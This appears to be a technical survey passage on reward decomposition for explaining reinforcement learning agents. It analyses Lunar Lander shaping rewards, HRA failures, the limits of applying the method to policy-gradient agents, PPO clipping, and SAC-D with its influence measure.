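|---|---|---|---|
| Coin | +4 | 0 | +4 |
| Cliff | 0 | −10 | +10 |
| Gold | 0 | +10 | −10 |
| Time | −2 | −2 | 0 |
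| Total | +2 | −2 | +4 |

Moving right gives up 10 points of gold. Avoiding the cliff exactly offsets that loss, so the MSX also needs the coin. But the trained agent slightly overestimated the cliff penalty, which made the cliff sufficient on its own and removed the coin from the explanation. With a discount factor of 0.99, the gold should outweigh the cliff by about 0.1 points, so an error just above that was enough. A reader would have seen two large bars of almost equal size but not the coin, which accounts for the whole preference. Lemos solved this by adding the next-largest reason whenever the positive and negative sets differed by less than 3%.

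In another cell, three of the four moves were worth 0 before discounting, and discounting separated them by less than 0.2 points. Of these three, the agent chose the one that led to the gold and the cliff, but the explanation would have been about the coin if it had chosen either of the others. This is the near-tie problem described earlier, here in a trained agent. Lemos added a warning for cases in which two actions' totals differ by less than 1%.

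These results show a weakness in the 2019 accuracy measure. An average deviation close to zero doesn't guarantee a correct MSX, because the MSX depends on whether one sum exceeds another. A better test would also count how often the learned MSX matches the exact one.

Lemos concluded that the MSX was of little use in this environment because it either barely shortened the RDX or left out something the reader needed. The RDX had only six components, so it was already short enough. This is one developer's judgement, and Lemos notes that the MSX might be more useful with many more components.

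### Shaping rewards on the lander

For the lander, Juozapaitis and colleagues used eight components: crash, safe landing, fuel for the main engine, fuel for the side engines, and the four parts of the shaping reward. The networks had one hidden layer of 64 units. drDQN and drSARSA learned to land safely and consistently, while HRA's policy kept getting worse. The researchers left out the graphs because they resembled those for Cliffworld. They also don't report checking the component values, although they could have done so approximately by replaying an episode up to a chosen state, continuing from there many times and adding up the component rewards.

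Their main finding was that shaping rewards almost entirely governed the choices of the two successful agents. In a typical state close to the pad, drDQN preferred firing the main engine to doing nothing. The researchers expected the crash penalty to be the main reason, but the MSX consisted of the rewards for low speed and closeness to the pad. They found the same pattern at other points in the episode and considered it a warning, since a designer wants the agent to pursue the real goal rather than the training aid. Lemos finds the same chart less worrying, because on the lander a high shaping reward also leads to a good overall result.

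The finding accurately describes the bars, but there are several reasons not to conclude that the agent was indifferent to crashing.

The first is that an action value covers one action followed by the trained policy. According to *lunar_lander.py*, the source code of the standard environment, one step lasts a fiftieth of a second. A competent agent that does nothing for one step can correct this at the next. If the idle step raises the risk of a crash by a tenth of a percentage point, the crash and landing components together change by 0.2 points, which is less than the 0.3-point penalty for firing the main engine. The crash bar can therefore be tiny at every step even if the crash penalty had a large effect on the policy during training. To measure that effect, the researchers would have had to train an agent without the crash penalty.

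The form of the shaping reward matters as well. In the standard environment, as *Reward Observability and the Limits of Offline Checkpoint Selection* (2026) sets out, it is the change from one step to the next in a potential, a score for how good the lander's situation is:

φ = −100 × distance − 100 × speed − 100 × |angle| + 10 × legs on the ground

*Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020) describes the best-known kind of shaping, which adds the reward γφ(s′) − φ(s). This reward changes the value of every action in a state by the same amount, −φ(s), so the optimal policy stays the same. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (2011) shows that adding it has the same effect on learning as starting with different Q-values. In an RDX, the bar for this reward would be zero, because −φ(s) cancels when one action's value is subtracted from the other's.

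The lander's shaping reward lacks the factor γ, and on the last step the environment replaces it with +100 or −100. For an agent with a discount factor of 0.99, the expected sum of shaping rewards then has three parts:

- −φ(s), which is the same for every action and cancels in an RDX;
- 0.01 times the discounted sum of the potentials in later states;
- the discounted potential in the last state before the episode ends.

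Only the second and third parts can produce bars, and the third depends heavily on how the episode ends. A lander resting on the pad with both legs down has a potential of about +20, while one about to hit the ground at a speed of 1 on the environment's scale has about −100. The "speed" bar therefore includes much of the difference between landing and crashing. Juozapaitis and colleagues modified the simulator slightly and do not specify whether they kept this form, but if they did, the speed and crash components overlap.

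The shaping reward is more than a training aid, because it alone makes the pad a better place to land than anywhere else. According to Gymnasium's documentation, the lander receives its 100 points when it comes to rest, whether or not it is on the pad. If the designer wants the lander to reach the pad, closeness to it should influence the agent's choices.

### Early crashes and positive penalties

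HRA's lander either drifted out of the frame or toppled over and hit the ground. Shortly before one crash, the agent preferred doing nothing to firing the main engine. In the RDX, this preference came from lower penalties for fuel, speed and an unstable angle. Juozapaitis and colleagues concluded that the agent was ending the episode early to avoid further penalties.

The learning rule makes this plausible. HRA trains its fuel component as if the engines will stay off from now on, and its crash component as if every later action will serve only to prevent a crash. Waiting one more step therefore seems to lose little reward until a crash is unavoidable. The researchers do not report how often the agent crashed for this reason, so the chart illustrates one case.

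They also found that HRA predicted very large positive values for components that they say can only be negative, such as the speed penalty. They traced this to Adam, whose adaptive step sizes can push a prediction slightly above zero early in training. The learning rule then uses that prediction in its targets, so the error can grow. HRA is especially prone to this because each component's target takes the highest value among the next actions, which favours overestimates.

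A positive value is certainly an error for fuel, but it may be correct for speed. In the standard environment, a lander that slows from 0.5 to 0.4 receives 10 points for speed, so its speed component can correctly be positive, up to 100 times the current speed. "Huge" values could still exceed this limit. The explanation involving Adam is plausible, but the researchers do not report testing it by training the same agent with another optimiser.

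This case is the clearest argument for using decomposition as a debugging tool. A state's total value can be positive or negative, so its sign doesn't indicate an error. The value of a component that contains only penalties should never be positive, and a program can check this throughout training.

### Whether other methods could have found the same things

Lunar Lander's source code alone suggests that shaping rewards dominate. Juozapaitis and colleagues write that, to the best of their knowledge, only their approach could reveal this, which is too strong as a general claim. The lander starts about 1.4 units from the pad, so its potential starts at about −140 or lower and rises to about +20 after a good landing. It therefore collects at least 160 points of shaping reward before discounting, compared with 100 for landing and a loss of about 30 for fuel.

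Logging the rewards would also show it. MO-Gymnasium's version of the lander reports the shaping reward separately, so anyone can add it up for any kind of agent. Renforce Dynamics, a robotics toolkit, exposes individual reward terms for the same purpose. Research on misleading shaping rewards is much older than reward decomposition. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) traced some well-known "bugs" to shaping rewards that are not based on a potential.

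However, a log shows how much reward the agent collected, which can be misleading about why it chose its actions. Shaping rewards of the form γφ(s′) − φ(s) could add hundreds of points to an episode without favouring any action over another. Explaining a single choice requires comparing the component returns after each action. Repeated simulation from the same state can provide these returns without a decomposed agent, and *CrystalBox*, by Patel, Abdu Jyothi and Narodytska, later introduced a way to estimate them for agents that are already trained. The claim does hold in a narrower sense, since decomposition shows the values the agent itself compared, including their errors. Simulation would have shown what the HRA agent was going to earn at the wall, but not that the agent expected gold.

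### The range of the tests

All the agents in these tests chose among four actions by comparing action values. The largest state was a list of eight numbers, far simpler than a camera image or the state of a complex game. Juozapaitis and colleagues did not test policy-gradient agents or continuous actions.

No one outside the research team used the interface. The researchers intended it first for experts in reinforcement learning. The insights they report are their own, about agents they had built and an algorithm whose flaw they already understood. They do not compare the interface with other debugging tools or report how often a chart led them to a wrong conclusion. A large study in which non-experts watched an agent play a strategy game was already under way.

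## Why the method does not carry over directly to policy-gradient and continuous-control agents

In 2024, Patel and colleagues, who developed CrystalBox for agents that manage video streams and internet connections, argued that reward decomposition does not suit these agents for three reasons: Juozapaitis and colleagues designed it for Q-learning, Q-learning cannot handle the continuous tasks in this field, such as setting a connection's sending rate, and users must be able to change the agent's training.

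The objection is fair to the 2019 version of the method, but it combines problems with different causes. One is that the method requires access to training, which applies just as much to an ordinary DQN. An engineer about to train a new PPO agent has that access but still cannot use the method as it stands.

### The component values still add up

The additive identity still holds for these agents, since the proof by MacGlashan and colleagues covers any fixed policy, whichever algorithm produced it. Patel and colleagues rely on the same identity in their explanations. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (2025) extends it by splitting each component value by time step, which shows how much of a reward the policy is expected to bring at each future step.

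The identity still requires the reward to be a sum, and rewards for continuous-control agents are not always sums. In *DriveZero* (2026), a driving system from the car maker Xiaomi, the reward is a product of six scores for safety, compliance and comfort, plus a bonus for reaching the goal and penalties for serious events. The product can have its own component value, but that value cannot be split into a sum of values for the six scores.

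### A policy network does not consult the values

A greedy agent acts on the numbers in its explanation. A policy network does not, and this is the most serious obstacle. Suppose that a driving agent can go left or right, and that somebody has worked out the exact component values for its policy:

| | Left | Right | Left minus right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety component | −1 | −6 | +5 |
| Speed component | 4 | 7 | −3 |
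| Total action value | 3 | 1 | +2 |
| Probability under the policy | 0.2 | 0.8 | |

A greedy agent with these values would go left, and the RDX would explain why, since 5 points of safety outweigh 3 points of speed. But this agent goes right four times out of five. For that choice, the RDX shows a gain of 3 for speed and a loss of 5 for safety, which is a reason to go left. No MSX exists for going right, because no set of its advantages outweighs its disadvantages.

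The bars correctly describe the consequences of each action, but they do not show why the agent goes right. It may do so for the sake of speed, because it learned to go right at similar-looking junctions where right was the better choice, or because it started training with a preference for right and has not yet lost it.

*Strategy Masking* (2025) multiplies each component value of a value-based agent by an adjustable weight before the agent compares its actions. Standard reward decomposition sets every weight to 1. Changing the weights after training changes the agent's behaviour, so the component values affect its decisions. Reweighting the critic's component values in a trained actor-critic agent would change the chart but not the agent's actions.

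There are several reasons why an actor may not choose the action its critic rates highest. *CGAR* (2022), which proposes a way to narrow the gap, reports that the actor is usually less well optimised than it could be against its current critic. The critic keeps changing during training, so the actor lags behind it. *Actor-Free Continuous Control via Structurally Maximizable Q-Functions* (2025) adds that an actor trained by following the critic's gradient finds only locally optimal actions. If the critic rates both hard left and hard right above going straight, such an actor can settle on the lower-rated of the two. The critic may also be wrong, in which case the policy can be better than the chart suggests.

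*DriveZero* gives some idea of how much such disagreements hurt a well-trained agent's performance. It trains a driving policy with PPO and then adds a search that runs while the car is driving. The search keeps the policy's preferred action as the default and samples several alternatives. It simulates a few steps after each action and scores the action by adding the rewards from those steps to the critic's estimate for the final state. An alternative replaces the default only if its score is higher by a set margin. The search raised the policy's mean score on the nuPlan driving benchmark slightly, from 93.01 to 93.57.

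The search also partly restores the link between values and choices. The critic has one output per reward term, so a developer could split each candidate action's score by term and use an RDX to explain why the system replaced one action with another. The explanation would have to include the margin, because the system keeps the default action when an alternative is only slightly better. It would not explain why the policy preferred the default.

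The link is fairly strong in SAC, which trains its actor to choose actions that the critic rates highly. MacGlashan and colleagues acknowledge that it is weaker in methods that train the policy on the returns it collected. If the chart and the agent's behaviour agree, that is some evidence of why a SAC agent chose an action, but much less for REINFORCE, whose training involves nothing resembling the chart.

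CrystalBox has the same problem. It predicts a controller's component returns without changing the controller. When it shows that medium video quality will cause less stalling than high quality, it is forecasting the effects of the action. Patel and colleagues read this forecast as the reason for the controller's choice. That is reasonable if the controller learned in training to choose actions for their returns, but this is an assumption that an accurate forecast does not confirm.

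### State values are not enough

The driving example used component values for both actions, which many policy-gradient methods never learn. PPO learns only state values, so splitting its critic gives component state values, V_c(s), which predict how much of each reward component the policy will collect from state s onwards.

Munn, Tidd and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution*, trained a PPO critic of this kind for simulated robots, with one output per reward component. Their aim was to improve learning, not to explain the robots' choices. The component state values add up to the total state value and can help in following an episode. For example, if the safety value drops sharply, something has gone wrong.

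They do not compare actions, however. In the driving example, the component state values are averages over the policy's two actions:

V_safety = 0.2 × (−1) + 0.8 × (−6) = −5.0

V_speed = 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 7 = 6.4

They add up to 1.4, the total state value. From −5.0 and 6.4 alone, nobody could tell that left is the safer direction. Recovering the action values takes a further ingredient, which appears in the formula that Vernade and colleagues give for the total and that applies equally to each component:

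Q_c(s, a) = r_c(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′|s, a) V_c(s′)

The sum runs over the possible next states s′, and p(s′|s, a) is the probability of reaching each one. The agent does not know these probabilities. A developer can estimate the sum by repeated simulation from state s. This is easy for the lander but not for a controller in use on the internet, because the next state depends on future network conditions, which Patel and colleagues say nobody can currently model well.

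Without a simulator, what remains is the one transition that the agent experienced. The reward and the next state give a one-step estimate of the component advantage for the action that the agent took:

δ_c = r_c + γ V_c(s′) − V_c(s)

On average, this estimate equals the true component advantage if the component state values are exact, but a single estimate can be far off. Suppose the lander's crash component has a state value of −10. Doing nothing leads to a state worth −5 four times out of five, and the other time a gust catches the lander and leads to a state worth −30. Ignoring discounting and any immediate penalty, the average is −10, so the crash advantage of doing nothing is 0. But a single estimate will be either +5 or −20. A bar chart of either number would be misleading, and neither number gives any information about firing the main engine, which the agent did not try.

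PPO normally combines the one-step estimates from many successive steps, a method known as generalised advantage estimation:

A_c = δ_c,t + γλ δ_c,t+1 + (γλ)² δ_c,t+2 + …

The parameter λ controls how far into the future the estimate extends. A higher value makes the estimate depend less on an accurate critic and more on luck. The formula is linear, so the component estimates still add up to the total estimate. The sample code in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* sets γ to 0.99 and λ to 0.95. With these settings, an event 20 steps later still has about 29% of its full weight. On the lander, the agent makes 20 further choices in those 20 steps, which take 0.4 seconds. A bar for "firing the engine now" would therefore also include the effects of luck and of the agent's mistakes shortly afterward.

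*Actor-Accelerated Policy Dual Averaging for Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Action Spaces* (2026) measured such errors in four simulated control tasks by comparing advantage estimates with the results of 1,000-step simulations. It separated the random part of the error from the systematic part, and found that the random part was generally larger and more variable. The paper acknowledges that this method is approximate. It also measured only total advantages, so the errors in individual components could be larger.

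This obstacle is easier to remove than the previous one. A developer can train an additional critic, either alongside the PPO agent or afterwards, to predict component action values for the agent's policy. As in drSARSA, the training target uses the next action the policy actually takes, so training requires no search for the best action, but the agent still does not use the critic's predictions to choose its actions.

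### Finding the best of infinitely many actions

drQ needs the action with the highest total value twice: once to act, and once in every training target. *Actor-Free Continuous Control via Structurally Maximizable Q-Functions* describes both searches as infeasible for continuous actions in their standard form, which computes the value of every action.

This supports a weaker statement than the one Patel and colleagues make. Q-learning can be applied to continuous control, and researchers have done so in at least four ways:

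- They can search by sampling. QT-Opt, a system for robotic grasping, scores a set of random actions, keeps the best and samples again around them.
- They can restrict the form of the Q-function. Normalised advantage functions make it a quadratic function of the action, so that a formula gives the location of the peak. The 2025 work on actor-free control also builds the Q-function so that its maximum is easy to find, and does without an actor altogether.
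- They can train a second network to propose the best action. *Greedy Actor-Critic* (2018) does this with a mixture of bell curves and takes the centre of the more heavily weighted one. On two simulated tasks, up to ten further steps of uphill search from that point led to very similar learning curves, so the proposal was already good enough for training.
- They can divide each number in the action into a few levels. This turns the problem back into a discrete one, although the number of combinations grows quickly. The half-cheetah has six joints. Three torque levels per joint give 729 possible actions, and eleven levels give almost 1.8 million, so a practical method has to choose the level for each joint separately.

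None of this shows that Q-learning would manage internet traffic well, and an operator with a working controller has little reason to replace it just to get explanations. But the obstacle is convenience and performance rather than principle.

A decomposed version is possible in principle too. If every component value is a quadratic function of the action, their sum is also quadratic, and a formula gives the best action for the total as long as the sum curves downwards. Sampling also works, because the search needs only the sum of the components for each candidate action. An approximate search may miss the best action, but the additive identity still holds, because it requires only that every component use the same next action. The component values then describe the policy that the search produces, and they explain the agent's behaviour if it uses the same search when it acts.

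Comparing actions is a separate difficulty that a better search does not solve. An RDX compares the chosen action with one particular alternative. On the lander with four commands, a reader can look at all three alternatives. With a continuous throttle there are infinitely many, and the explanation for the chosen setting depends on which alternative the reader picks.

Suppose that a throttle setting a between 0 and 1 has a crash component of −20(1 − a)² and a fuel component of −10a. The best setting is 0.75. Compared with three alternatives, it has the following advantages and disadvantages:

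| Alternative setting | Crash component | Fuel component | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (engine off) | +18.75 | −7.50 | +11.25 |
| 0.74 | +0.102 | −0.100 | +0.002 |
| 1 (full throttle) | −1.25 | +2.50 | +1.25 |

It is correct to say that the agent chose 0.75 to avoid a crash, if the alternative is switching the engine off, or to save fuel, if the alternative is full throttle. The comparison with 0.74 gives two bars of almost equal size and opposite sign. This is because a small change in the action at a peak of the total leaves the total almost unchanged, so if one component gains, the others must lose about as much. An error of 0.003 in either bar would be enough to reverse the comparison.

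A developer can reduce the problem by comparing the chosen action with a fixed alternative that means something to the reader, such as leaving the engine off or repeating the previous action. Patel and colleagues used the previous action, comparing a drop in video quality with staying at the last quality level. For continuous actions, MacGlashan and colleagues introduced a measure called influence, which needs no alternative action. It estimates how far the action would shift if one reward component were absent.

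### Random draws and entropy bonuses

A stochastic policy fixes only the probability of each action. If the driving agent's policy gives left a probability of 0.2 and the agent turns left, the immediate cause is the random draw, not a difference in expected reward. An explanation can at most address why the policy gives left that probability, which may not satisfy someone who has just watched the car turn left.

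Many developers remove the randomness after training. *DriveZero*'s policy, for example, samples its actions during training and takes the most likely action during evaluation. This makes the choice repeatable, but the component values can still include penalties for random swerves that the car will no longer make, which is the same problem drSARSA has.

Some algorithms also reward randomness. SAC adds a bonus for entropy, a measure of how evenly the policy spreads its probabilities, and multiplies it by a weight α. For a fixed set of action values, the policy that maximizes expected value plus this bonus gives each action a probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/α). If going left has a total value of 3 and the other action has a total of 1, the policy goes left with probability 0.88 when α is 1 and 0.60 when α is 5. The policy therefore takes the worse action 12% or 40% of the time by design,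 but the bars for safety and speed are the same in both cases.

However, the bonus only moves the probabilities towards an even split, so it cannot reverse a preference. If a policy goes right with probability 0.8 although left has the higher total, something else must be the cause, such as incomplete training.

An explanation can partly account for the entropy bonus by treating it as a reward component, as SAC-D does. That component covers the randomness of later actions, but the bonus for the current action enters the actor's training separately, so it appears in none of the bars. PPO implementations usually leave entropy out of the rewards. The sample code in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* adds it to the training loss with a weight of 0.01, so it affects the policy without appearing in any component value.

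### Splitting the policy gradient

Policy-gradient methods do contain an exact split of their own, in the rule that trains the policy. For a policy with weights θ, the gradient of the expected return J can be written with the advantage A(s, a):

∇J = E[∇ ln π(a|s) A(s, a)]

Because the advantage is a sum of component advantages, the gradient splits in the same way as the action values:

∇J = E[∇ ln π(a|s) Σ_c A_c(s, a)]

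= Σ_c E[∇ ln π(a|s) A_c(s, a)]

= Σ_c g_c

Each g_c is the direction in which component c alone would push the policy's weights. Training updates the weights by the sum of the g_c, so they directly affect a policy-gradient agent, unlike the action values.

In the driving example, suppose that a single adjustable number z sets the probability of going right, as 1/(1 + e^−z). At a probability of 0.8, a small change in z changes the probability by 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 times as much. The gradient for z in this state is then 0.16 times the difference between the two action values:

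- safety contributes 0.16 × (−6 + 1) = −0.80;
- speed contributes 0.16 × (7 − 4) = +0.48;
- together they contribute −0.32.

The next update will make going right less likely because the safety component counts against it more strongly than the speed component favors it. The RDX therefore explains how training is about to change the agent's choice, even though it does not explain why the agent made that choice.

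Splitting the current advantage by reward component doesn't explain why the agent currently goes right, because its policy is the result of many earlier updates. Those updates used advantages from earlier versions of the critic. Updates from other states also changed the policy in this one, because all states share the network's weights. To attribute the present choice to components, a developer would have to record the split throughout training and then work out how each weight change affected this state. The choice also depends partly on the starting weights, which can't be attributed to any component.

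The size of a component's gradient is also an unreliable measure of its importance. If the policy goes right with probability 0.99, the factor of 0.16 falls to about 0.01, and every component's contribution shrinks with it, even when the action has a large effect on safety. In a fully trained agent, the components can have large gradients in opposite directions that add up to zero.

Developers can still use the split during training to see which reward components conflict, which the total gradient would hide. Munn and colleagues counted the pairs of components whose gradients conflicted, meaning they pointed more than 90 degrees apart. The average ranged from 0.15 pairs for a simulated quadcopter to about 31 for a two-legged robot that has to walk and handle objects. Their method uses this information to protect task rewards from penalties on effort and style, by removing the conflicting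 part of a penalty's gradient.

PPO implementations commonly rescale the advantages in each batch to a standard deviation of 1. Rescaling each component separately would change the agent's goal, and the components would no longer add up to the rescaled total. If safety advantages have a standard deviation of 10 and fuel advantages have one of 0.1, separate rescaling would make fuel count a hundred times more relative to safety. Munn and colleagues avoid this by centring each component and dividing all of them by the standard deviation of their sum.

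### How clipping breaks the sum

PPO does not follow the plain policy gradient, because it limits how far each batch of experience can move the policy. The limit depends on the ratio ρ between the new and the old probability of the action that the agent took. For each sample, PPO maximises

min[ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A]

where clip keeps the ratio within the given bounds and ε is typically 0.2. If the advantage is positive, training raises the action's probability until the ratio reaches 1.2, and the sample then stops having any effect. If the advantage is negative, training lowers the probability until the ratio reaches 0.8. Whether a sample still counts therefore depends on the sign of the total advantage, and a component can have the opposite sign.

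Take an action with component advantages of +3 and −2, and hence a total of +1. The table shows how strongly the sample pushes the ratio upwards, first under ordinary PPO and then with each component clipped by itself:

| Ratio ρ | PPO on the total | Component +3 alone | Component −2 alone | Sum of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | +1 | +3 | 0 | +3 |
| 1.0 | +1 | +3 | −2 | +1 |
| 1.3 | 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 |

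The sum of the separately clipped components matches PPO only in the middle row. At a ratio of 1.3, the sample has no effect on PPO's update, but the components push the action's probability down. At 0.7, they push it up three times as hard as PPO does. The two versions agree whenever the ratio is within the clipping bounds or all the components have the same sign. They therefore agree at the first update on a new batch, when the policy has not changed and every ratio is 1.

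A developer can still split a PPO update exactly by discarding the samples that PPO clips because of their total advantage and dividing the gradient from the remaining samples among the components. But each component's share then depends on all the other components, because they help determine which samples remain. For example, increasing the crash penalty could change the fuel component's share of an update even if every fuel advantage stayed the same.

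Munn and colleagues clip each component separately, so the gradients they analyse belong to a modified algorithm. They also tested this modification without any treatment of conflicts. Its returns were on average 2.1% higher than ordinary PPO's across 13 robot tasks, and 12% lower across two tasks with additional objectives. Clipping may not be the only cause of these differences, but splitting the objective this way clearly changes training.

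The same qualification applies to language models. In *ORPG*, Fang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a four-billion-parameter model on two rewards at a time: helpfulness and harmlessness in one setting, and correct answers and short answers in the other. The method computes a gradient from each reward's clipped objective, then adds the two gradients with weights that depend on the angle between them. Every update is therefore a weighted sum of two known parts, before an optional penalty and the optimiser's adjustments, and a developer could report how much each reward contributed. In the helpfulness setting, the two gradients were compatible for most of training.

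Such a report would describe updates in ORPG but not in standard GRPO, which combines the rewards before clipping. It would also be coarse, because each reward gives a whole response a single advantage, which training applies to every token (a word or part of a word). The harmlessness gradient can show that training made a certain refusal more likely, but not which words in the refusal earned the reward or why the model later refused a particular user.

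## Benchmarks of a decomposed critic in continuous control

MacGlashan and colleagues at Sony AI showed how to split the critic of an actor-critic agent by reward component, and tested whether the split harms the agent's performance. After two corrections, their algorithm, SAC-D, did about as well as ordinary soft actor-critic (SAC) on eight standard control tasks. They wanted to help developers find out why an agent is learning badly, whereas Juozapaitis and colleagues had wanted to explain an agent's actions to its users.

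### A recipe in three steps

The recipe works for any critic that predicts action values:

1. Give the critic network one output per reward component instead of a single output.
2. Update each output with the original algorithm's rule, using that component's reward in place of the total reward.
3. Add up the outputs, each multiplied by its component's weight, and use the total to improve the policy as the original algorithm would.

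The third step covers algorithms such as SAC, which move the actor along the critic's gradient, and algorithms that first calculate a better action distribution and then fit the actor to it.

In SAC-D, every output's training target uses the same next action, drawn from the current policy. The component values therefore refer to one policy and add up to its total value. As with drSARSA, that policy includes random variation. The researchers evaluated their agents using the policy's mean action instead, so the component values describe a slightly different agent from the one evaluated.

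### From SAC to SAC-D

SAC trains an actor and two critics, and keeps a slowly changing target copy of each critic. It needs two critics because the actor seeks out actions with high predicted values, including those whose values are too high by mistake. Taking the lower of the two predictions counteracts this bias. The training target is

y = r + γ [min Q(s′, a′) − α ln π(a′|s′)]

where the minimum is over the two target critics and the last term is the entropy bonus. SAC-D treats this bonus as one more reward component, so the critic for a lander with nine reward components has ten outputs. The published formula for the extra component lacks the minus sign. This is presumably a misprint, because the formula as printed would penalise randomness.

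The first correction concerns the two critics. Applying the recipe literally means taking the lower prediction separately for each component. Suppose that two critics make these predictions for a walking robot:

| | Forward progress | Falling | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First critic | 10 | −4 | 6 |
| Second critic | 8 | −1 | 7 |
| Lower value for each component | 8 | −4 | 4 |

Ordinary SAC would use a total of 6. The literal version uses 4, which is lower than either critic's total. HRA has the opposite error, a total that is too high. SAC-D takes all its component values from the critic with the lower total, here 10 and −4.

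The second correction addresses conflicts between the critic's outputs. They share hidden layers, so a change that improves the prediction for falling may worsen the one for forward progress. Conflict-averse gradient descent (CAGrad), a method from multi-task learning, reweights the components' gradients at every step. It looks for the weights that minimise

g_w · g₀ + c |g₀| |g_w|

where g₀ is the plain average of the component gradients, g_w is their weighted average, and c, set to 0.5, controls how far the update may depart from the plain average. The resulting update helps most where the improvement would otherwise be smallest.

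Munn and colleagues also resolve conflicts between gradients, but they do so in the actor's update, which changes the trade-offs that the policy learns. SAC-D uses CAGrad only to train the critic, and its actor still maximises the ordinary total.

### The benchmark

The eight environments were the continuous Lunar Lander, Bipedal Walker, a harder version of it with obstacles, and five simulated bodies: Hopper, Half Cheetah, Walker2d, Ant and Humanoid. All of them already calculated their rewards as sums of terms, so the researchers only had to expose those terms. They trained each algorithm ten times per environment and ran ten test episodes with each final policy. To combine results across environments, they normalised the scores and averaged the middle half of them.

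They kept the published settings for SAC and did not tune them for the new algorithms. The comparison therefore shows what happens when a developer adds decomposition to an existing setup:

| Algorithm | Choice between the two critics | CAGrad | Performance compared with SAC | Training steps per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | Lower total | No | – | 174 |
| SAC-D-Naive | Lower value per component | No | Clearly worse overall | Not reported |
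| SAC-D | Lower total | No | Similar or slightly worse, but much worse on Ant | 142 |
| SAC-D-CAGrad | Lower total | Yes | Slightly better overall, with more varied scores | 26 |

On the harder Bipedal Walker, splitting the critic made training about 18% slower, while CAGrad made it almost seven times slower than SAC because it solves an additional optimisation problem at every step. The researchers used a general-purpose solver and suggest that a more specialised one could reduce this slowdown.

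SAC-D-CAGrad clearly outperformed SAC on the harder Bipedal Walker, but a difference in training speed could have distorted this result. One process collected experience while another trained the networks, so slower training could mean more new experience per update. The researchers repeated the comparison with exactly one update per environment step, and SAC-D-CAGrad was still ahead after a million updates. They suggest that predicting several components may help the network learn useful features, but make no strong claim about when it will.

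The benchmark shows that developers can obtain component values with little loss in performance. It does not measure how accurate, and therefore how trustworthy, each value is. MacGlashan and colleagues compared predictions with actual returns on the lander, but did not report the accuracy of every component across the eight environments.

### Why SAC-D failed on Ant

Even an untrained Ant, a four-legged robot, rarely ends an episode by failing, so the replay buffer contains few terminal transitions. When an episode ends, the robot receives no more rewards for forward progress or staying healthy and no more control penalties, so the correct value of every component suddenly changes. The critic predicted these rare events badly, and the resulting large gradients destabilised training.

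Ordinary SAC may have performed better because the changes partly cancel in the total. Losing future forward progress lowers the value, while avoiding future control costs raises it. A critic with a separate output for each component has to predict each change in full.

The researchers tested this explanation by training both algorithms on a version of Ant that never ends early. Both did better, the gap between them shrank substantially, and the critic's losses became much smaller. Careful handling of episode endings might therefore make CAGrad unnecessary in some environments.

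CAGrad helped on the standard Ant because it tended to give the lowest weights to the components with the largest losses. This protects the shared network, but it also weakens the corrections to the worst predictions. Anyone who uses the component values as explanations should therefore check the low-weight components especially carefully.

### Influence

With continuous actions, an RDX depends heavily on which alternative action the reader picks. MacGlashan and colleagues avoid this choice with a measure called influence. In its ideal form, the influence of component i in state s is the distance between the action the best policy takes and the action the best policy would take if component i did not exist.

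Calculating this would require training a new agent for each component, so the researchers make two approximations. They first keep the current policy's action values and compare the action that maximises the total, Q, with the one that maximises the total without component i, Q₋ᵢ. Finding these actions is still slow and sensitive to noise, so they replace each search with a single step of size λ uphill from the policy's current action ā. The two steps start at the same point, which therefore cancels:

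I_i = λ |∇Q(s, ā) − ∇Q₋ᵢ(s, ā)|

The gradients are with respect to the action. This formula can be simplified, because Q₋ᵢ is just Q − w_i Q_i, where w_i is the component's weight:

I_i = λ |w_i ∇Q_i(s, ā)|

A component's influence is thus the size of its weighted gradient, multiplied by a constant. The other components affect it only through the action at which the gradient is taken. Dividing each influence by the sum of all influences gives the component's fractional influence, or share, and removes λ.

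A component with a large value can have no influence at all. Suppose that an action is a single number a, all weights are 1, and the component values are

Q₁ = 10, Q₂ = −(a − 1)², Q₃ = −3(a + 1)²

The second component is highest at a = 1 and the third at a = −1. Their sum is highest at a = −0.5:

| Component | Value at −0.5 | Gradient at −0.5 | Share by gradient | Best action without it | Change in action | Share by change |
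|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q₁ | 10 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Q₂ | −2.25 | 3 | 0.5 | −1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Q₃ | −0.75 | −3 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.75 |

Both methods correctly give Q₁ no influence, because the agent gets those 10 points whatever it does. Removing Q₃ changes the best action three times as much as removing Q₂, but the gradient version gives Q₂ and Q₃ equal shares.

The tie occurs because the components' gradients add up to zero at a peak of the total, so if only two components depend on the action, their gradients must be equal and opposite. The gradient version ignores how sharply the remaining components curve. Removing Q₃ leaves the gently curved Q₂, whose peak is 1.5 away from the current action, while removing Q₂ leaves the more sharply curved Q₃, whose peak is only 0.5 away.

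No component can have a share above one half at such a peak, because its gradient must balance the others combined. A larger share is a sign that the action is not at an unrestricted peak of the components being compared. The actor may not have caught up with the critic, the action may be at the edge of the permitted range, or the entropy bonus may be pulling the action away from the peak.

The researchers illustrate influence with a similar case, in which one component has low influence because a second outweighs it and a third is nearly flat. That interpretation fits the version that searches for the best action again, but the first two components would have equal influence under the gradient formula if the action were exactly at the peak.

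Influence also has no sign, so a high value for fuel does not show whether that component is pushing the throttle up or down. The gradient contains this information, and a developer could show it as well.

### Reading influence during training and in single episodes

Averaged over ten training runs on the lander, the influence of the crash penalty started high and then fell, while the landing reward had almost no influence at first. The researchers conclude that the agent learns to avoid crashing before it learns to land. The shaping rewards for position, angle and speed kept a large influence, and the researchers suggest that the agent may rely too much on them, much as Juozapaitis and colleagues did in 2019. These results call for the same caution, because the speed and crash components may overlap.

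Several components never gained much influence. The researchers say these might be unnecessary or might need more attention from the designer. The designer cannot tell which from influence alone, and the two cases call for opposite changes to the reward function.

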